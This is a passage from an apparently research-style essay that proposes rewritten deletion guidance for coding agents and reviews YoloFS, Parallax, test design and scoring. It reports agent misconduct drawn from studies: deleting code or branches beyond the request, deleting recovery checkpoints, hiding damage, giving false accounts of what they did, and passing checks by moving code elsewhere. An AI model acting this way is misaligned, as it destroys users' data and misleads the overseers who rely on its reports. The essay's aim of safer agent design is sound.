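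*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With illustrative rates of 30% and 20%, *n* would be about 290, or 580 runs in total. Testing whether the effect of the wording differs by ten points between recoverable and unrecoverable targets would take about four times as many runs. Repeated runs on one task aren't fully independent, so the researchers would also need many tasks. Wynter used the pull request rather than the run as the unit of comparison for this reason.

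The agents should also see no obvious sign that they are in a test, because they might behave more carefully if they noticed. To avoid this, Lim and Neo cut real coding sessions off partway through and had another model continue as the user. A judge comparing these continuations with other real sessions picked the continuation as the real one 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for scenarios built from scratch. In 900 continuations, no agent said outright that it was being tested, although five raised the possibility.

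A test of whether cautious guidance causes soft fixes would need to cover more than one model and one kind of project. In another part of Xiao's study, agents read about a legal hold on a document, phrased either as a warning or as plain facts. On seven document-analysis tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro always held back after the warning and never after the plain facts. On seven publishing tasks, the wording made no difference.

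## How the guidance could be rewritten

Nobody can say how many soft fixes better wording would prevent until someone runs that experiment, but developers could fill some gaps in the current guidance now. Anthropic tells Claude Code to ask before deleting a file, but doesn't suggest saving a copy first or blocking the hazard while it waits for an answer.

The replacement below is an untested proposal. It applies only when the user wants something dangerous removed, and the existing caution would still cover everything else.

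Under rewritten guidance, an agent asked to get rid of something dangerous would finish only when nobody can run, read or use it, either in the live system or from a stored copy. Before deleting anything, the agent would save a copy, such as a commit, and check that it can be restored, but it would not keep copies of passwords, keys or personal data. If the user asked it to remove a particular thing, it could delete only that thing and would report any other danger it found. If the fix needed a deletion the user hadn't approved, the agent would first block the danger in a way it could undo, unless people depend on what it would be blocking. It would then ask for approval and record what is left to do, who must do it and by when. It would test from outside, by every route it could find, and check that everything around the hazard still works. Finally, it would report what it tested and whether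 the hazard is "removed" (gone or useless), "disabled" (someone could switch it back on) or "still live" (anyone can still use it).

### The reasons for each clause

#### Stating the result

The rule states the intended result first because an agent can follow an instruction about methods and still leave the hazard active, for example by deleting a leaked key from a file without revoking it.

The agent might reach the result in a way nobody wanted, such as taking the whole application offline to stop strangers from reading the debug page. The agents in *Fixed or Deleted?* made this kind of mistake when they cleared a defect by deleting the feature that contained it. The agent therefore also has to check that everything around the hazard still works. It can't know about every copy of the hazard, such as one on a colleague's laptop, so it should list the places it checked instead of claiming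 that no copies exist.

#### Saving a copy, then deleting

A saved copy gives the agent less reason to choose the soft fix, but the copy has to work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes an incident in which an agent copied files from iCloud, Apple's online storage, and then removed the originals. It had copied only zero-byte placeholders, and the user lost 110 legal documents. Saving a copy first did not prevent the loss, so the rule also requires the agent to check that it can restore the copy.

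Waghmare and Sufi similarly require the system to confirm that it has saved the prior state before treating an action as restorable. Restoring a saved file reverts only that file and doesn't undo a payment or an automated job that the change set off.

Their replay of recorded runs suggests this clause may not help much. They let the agent skip approval for adding text to a file if the system had saved a private copy. This removed one approval request across 1,209 ordinary runs and 14 across 949 runs in which an outsider had planted instructions. The exemption would probably prevent more interruptions in coding, where agents change files constantly. An attacker could also ask for a recoverable deletion, so a saved copy shouldn't replace the user's permission.

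#### Limiting what a request covers

A user who asks for the debug endpoint's removal has already approved it, so asking for confirmation only delays the fix. But that approval must cover only the endpoint. Anthropic's internal log of agents' misbehaviour includes a case in which an agent deleted remote Git branches after misinterpreting an instruction. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes another case, in which a user asked an agent to delete the files it had created and the agent deleted all the project's code.

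It can be hard to tell what "that thing" includes. The endpoint's routes are clearly part of it, and an agent that reads the request too narrowly can leave a second route open. But the handler may also use a helper function that other pages need, and deleting it would break those pages. A sensible rule is for the agent to delete whatever serves only the endpoint, and to list those files first.

"Close the security hole" doesn't name anything to delete, so the agent would have to ask before deleting anything. That may be too strict for a file in Git. With the illustrative figures used earlier, once a copy existed, it was worth waiting at most about 18 minutes for the user's answer. A team that commits everything could reasonably let the agent delete any committed file it has shown to be the source of the danger.

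#### Blocking the danger and asking

The agent blocks the dangerous page before it asks the user, so that the page isn't open while the user sleeps. It also names a person and a deadline for finishing the job, because its session will end and it won't come back on its own.

This can easily become a formality. A note in a text file doesn't make anyone act on the deadline, and the agent might assign the job to someone who has left the company. A scheduled test that starts failing at the deadline would be harder to ignore.

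Blocking a hazard can also do harm. If the hazard is a flaw in the login page, taking the page down would lock out every customer. In that case, the agent should leave the page up, report that the hazard is still live and urgently ask how to proceed.

#### Testing and reporting

An agent's own account of its work is weak evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes 152 reports of how an agent reacted after it caused damage or exposed a way to cause it. In 68% of them, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account of what happened. An agent could misuse the word "removed" in the same way, so it also has to say what it tested. The user can then repeat the test.

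The word "disabled" tells the user that part of the job remains, which "fixed" would not.

### The debug endpoint under each prompt

The "before" prompt condenses the care passage and the rule on unused code in *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, along with the paragraph on unattended work that Milco quotes:

> Edit files and run tests freely if you can undo the changes. Delete code if you are certain nothing uses it. Ask before deleting files or doing anything else destructive. If nobody is available, continue with reversible work and stop before any destructive action.

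The "after" prompt adds the proposed rule, which takes priority when the two conflict.

Suppose two routes, `/debug` and `/internal/debug`, lead to the same handler, and Git has the latest version of every file. The user has allowed the agent to deploy its changes. The user types "close the security hole" and goes to bed.

| Stage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the hazard | The agent finds `/debug` and its handler | The agent finds the handler, then searches for everything that leads to it and finds both routes |
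| Choosing a fix | It can't get approval to delete the file, so it comments out the `/debug` route | The user hasn't approved a deletion, so it comments out both routes |
| Testing | After deployment, it requests `/debug` and gets "not found" | After deployment, it requests both addresses from outside and gets "not found"; the rest of the site still works |
| Handing over | It leaves no record of the remaining work | It assigns the user an issue, due at noon, asking for permission to delete the handler |
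| Reporting | "I closed the security hole" | "Disabled, not removed" |
| At breakfast | `/internal/debug` still shows customer records to strangers | Both addresses are closed, and the user has one decision to make |

The "before" column shows one way the task could go wrong. Depending on how careful it is, an agent might find both routes under either prompt or miss the second route under both.

Under the revised rule, the agent's closing message could read:

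> I disabled the debug page but haven't removed it. `/debug` and `/internal/debug` both return "not found" from outside the network. The handler is still in the project, and restoring either route would expose it again. I have checked that I can restore the current version from Git. I don't know whether anything outside this project used the page. Could you approve the deletion by noon in the issue I assigned to you?

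If the user approves, the agent deletes the handler and both routes, deploys the change and requests the addresses again. It then closes the issue and reports that the endpoint is removed. If the user had typed "remove the debug endpoint" the night before, the agent could have done all this without asking, even while nobody was awake.

If the user never answers, the page stays disabled, and a scheduled test fails at noon if the agent or the team has set one up. The outcome is worse if the agent can't deploy, because its edits then exist only in the project and strangers can still read the records. In that case, its message should begin with "Still live".

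### Making deletion recoverable automatically

An agent can forget to save a copy, or save a useless one. The surrounding system can do it instead.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a file system that sits between the agent and the user's real files. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent but leaves the real file in place. The user later reviews all the changes and accepts or rejects them. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every operation and shows the agent which files each command changed, so the agent can go back if a command did something unexpected, without erasing the record of what happened.

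This covers changes made through shell commands, which the built-in undo features of Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot miss. Shell commands accounted for 65% of the damage in the incidents the researchers collected.

A test of YoloFS used 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly destroyed files. In one, a linter, a program that checks code for mistakes, deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in ten of the tasks. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, including a deployment script's deletion of the source folder, but the user could still reject them. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easier to spot than in a large project.

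On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS (99%) as without it (98%), and the user had to step in less often, an average of 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. YoloFS lets the agent change anything inside the project without asking, so deleting the debug handler needs no more approval than commenting out its route. This removes one incentive for a soft fix, but the researchers didn't test whether agents applied fewer soft fixes as a result.

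YoloFS could also mislead an agent about whether a hazard is gone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* explains that every command the agent runs accesses the files through YoloFS. If the agent deletes the handler and then tests the application, the handler will appear gone. But a web server running outside YoloFS would still have the real file and could serve the page. The deletion is only a soft fix until the user accepts it, so the agent shouldn't report "removed" before then.

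#### Parallax

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) separates the model that proposes actions from the program that carries them out. Before this program overwrites or deletes a file, a component called Chronicle saves the file's full contents, which the user can restore with a command. By default, Chronicle keeps up to 100 copies for up to 30 days. The agent can't change these copies, which is useful because, in one of the YoloFS researchers' reports, an agent deleted the checkpoints needed to recover from its own mass deletion.

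Fokou tested the checks that Parallax makes before an action, but reports no results for restoring files afterwards. Fokou bypassed the model and fed harmful actions straight into the system, as if an attacker had taken over the agent. Parallax blocked 277 of 280 harmful actions and none of 50 legitimate ones. A stricter setting blocked all 280 harmful actions, but also 18 of the legitimate ones.

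Some of these checks could make it harder to remove a hazard. Parallax refers doubtful actions to a separate model, which sees the action but not the conversation. This prevents an attacker from using the conversation to persuade the model, but it also hides the user's request for a deletion. If Parallax asks a person and gets no answer within 300 seconds, it refuses the action by default. This is a good default for a suspicious deletion, but it would leave the debug page open all night unless the agent had already blocked access to the page.

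Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code also uses models to decide which actions to approve. Its stated aim is to catch dangerous actions that don't match what the user intended, so it could in principle approve a deletion the user requested and block one the user didn't.

### When the saved copy is the hazard

Automatic copying causes trouble when the agent needs to remove information. Suppose the agent replaces a leaked key in a settings file while Parallax is running. Chronicle first copies the file, so the old key may stay on the machine for another 30 days, and the agent can't delete that copy. With YoloFS, the real file keeps the old key until the user accepts the change. YoloFS also uses a folder inside the project to store earlier versions of files the agent has edited, and any of those could contain the key.

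With a key, the user needs to be able to recover the service, not the key itself. Once every program uses a new key and the agent has revoked the old one, the saved copies of the old key no longer open anything. Revocation needs approval, so if nobody answers, the agent can prepare the new key but must report that the old one still works. Some services also let the owner reduce the old key's permissions in the meantime, which would limit the danger.

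Nobody can revoke a customer's address or medical history, so the agent has to avoid mistakes instead of planning to undo them. It can show the user which records it will erase, get approval and then erase them without making another copy. If the organisation insists on a short-lived copy in case the agent erases the wrong customer, someone other than the agent should control it. The agent should tell the user that the erasure isn't complete until that copy is deleted too.

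A system that copies files automatically therefore needs a list of exceptions. Parallax already labels data by sensitivity to stop an agent from leaking secrets, and a developer could use the same labels to keep sensitive files out of Chronicle. Deleting one of those files would then be irreversible, which is a good reason to require a person's approval first.

### Tests that fail while the hazard remains

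A test can enforce the required result even if the agent ignores the prompt. For the debug endpoint, the test would request every known address from outside the network and fail if any returned the page. Another test would check that the rest of the application still works.

The test itself needs checking. Ebrahimi and colleagues kept a deletion check only if it failed on the original code and passed after the developer's fix. Their checks looked for the unwanted code only in the function, class or module where it had been, so an agent could pass by moving the code elsewhere. A request from outside would catch the moved code if the page were still reachable, but it would miss a disabled handler left in the project, so a team that wants the code deleted needs both kinds of test.

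An incomplete test can lead an agent to fix less than it would with no test. *Fixed or Deleted?* describes a pull request in which four calls to a function were broken, but the external checker reported only one. With the checker's report, Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed only that call in four out of five runs. Without the report, it fixed all four calls in every run. Similarly, a test that requests only `/debug` could lead an agent to stop before it finds `/internal/debug`. The agent's instructions should therefore include a warning that the test may not cover every route.

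### Scoring both mistakes

A developer who trains or evaluates agents should count hazards left in place and needless deletions separately. A single score can hide a change from one mistake to the other. On CanItDelete, the set of 200 deletion tasks described earlier, GPT-4.1 solved 36% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 74%. Ebrahimi and colleagues also counted the two kinds of failure:

| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
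|---|---|---|
| Left some of the target code in place | 114 tasks | 20 tasks |
| Removed all of it, but made another wrong change | 14 tasks | 32 tasks |

The newer model is much better overall, but it spoiled a complete deletion more than twice as often, partly because it completed far more deletions and so had more chances to do so. The small model that Ebrahimi and colleagues trained on deletion examples changed in the same direction. MiniMax-M3 made fewer mistakes of both kinds than earlier MiniMax models, so this trade-off isn't inevitable.

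The choice of score can also change which model looks better. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Claude Fable 5.1 working alone got rid of the defect in 80% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 72%. When the researchers counted a run as a success only if it also kept the new files, Fable scored 45% and Sonnet 47%. They recommend that evaluations report deletion as a separate outcome.

Training tasks could come in pairs. In one, the debug page is a hazard and the agent should delete it. In the other, a nearly identical page has a login and a colleague uses it every day, so the agent should keep it. With equal numbers of each, an agent that always deletes and one that never does would both score 50%, and only an agent that can tell the pages apart would do better. The developer could also penalize reporting "removed" when the hazard is only disabled. No published training run appears to have used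 this scheme.

### Objections

#### More data loss

The revised rule lets an agent delete some things without asking, and agents tend to read permissions too broadly. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, agents took a user's impatience with questions about small chores as permission for serious actions. A mistake can do permanent damage. Among the 180 incidents and exploits for which the YoloFS researchers could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% caused damage that nobody could fully undo.

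The rule limits this risk by requiring a tested copy and a named target, but an agent that ignores the current warnings could ignore those conditions too. A sensible first trial would use projects where the system saves copies automatically, and would measure lost data as well as live hazards. If lost data rises and live hazards don't fall, the developer should go back to the old wording.

#### Misjudged hazards

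Agents often see problems that aren't there. *Fixed or Deleted?* included five pull requests with no defects and asked agents to review them and fix any problems. Working alone, Haiku edited the code in 64% of runs, Fable in 80% and Sonnet in all of them. An agent told to remove hazards might see hazards in a safe project.

Tests wouldn't necessarily expose the mistake. *The Order Is the Guarantee* (2026) describes a tool that proposes code to delete and accepts a deletion only if the tests still pass. The paper warns that the tool can still remove logging, monitoring, security checks or rare behaviour that no test covers, and that people need to review the result. An agent could delete an odd-looking security check and leave the application less safe even though every test passes.

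The revised rule lets an agent delete something without asking further only when the user has named it. An agent that finds a hazard on its own has to report it. Some real hazards will stay in place longer as a result, but this seems acceptable while agents raise so many false alarms.

#### A longer prompt

The proposed rule adds about 170 words to an already long prompt, and more instructions may not help. *Fixed or Deleted?* cites a study by Gloaguen and colleagues, who looked at files that give agents instructions about a project. Agents followed the instructions, but the files didn't generally improve their success and raised costs by more than 20%. In 56 of the 290 reports behind YoloFS, the agent broke an explicit rule, either because it ignored the rule or because the rule had dropped out of its context during a long session. Both findings are reasons to keep the proposed rule brief,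 though neither shows that a longer rule works less well than a shorter one.

A developer could cut it to three sentences:

> Remove the hazard itself, and save a copy first unless the copy would also be dangerous. If you aren't allowed to delete it, block it, ask, and say who must finish the job. Never call something removed if you have only disabled it.

This version is also untested. It leaves out the tests and the limit on what a request covers, so the surrounding system would have to provide them. That may be better anyway, because an outside test doesn't depend on the agent remembering its instructions, and in CanItDelete an explicit ban on workarounds barely changed how often models completed a deletion.
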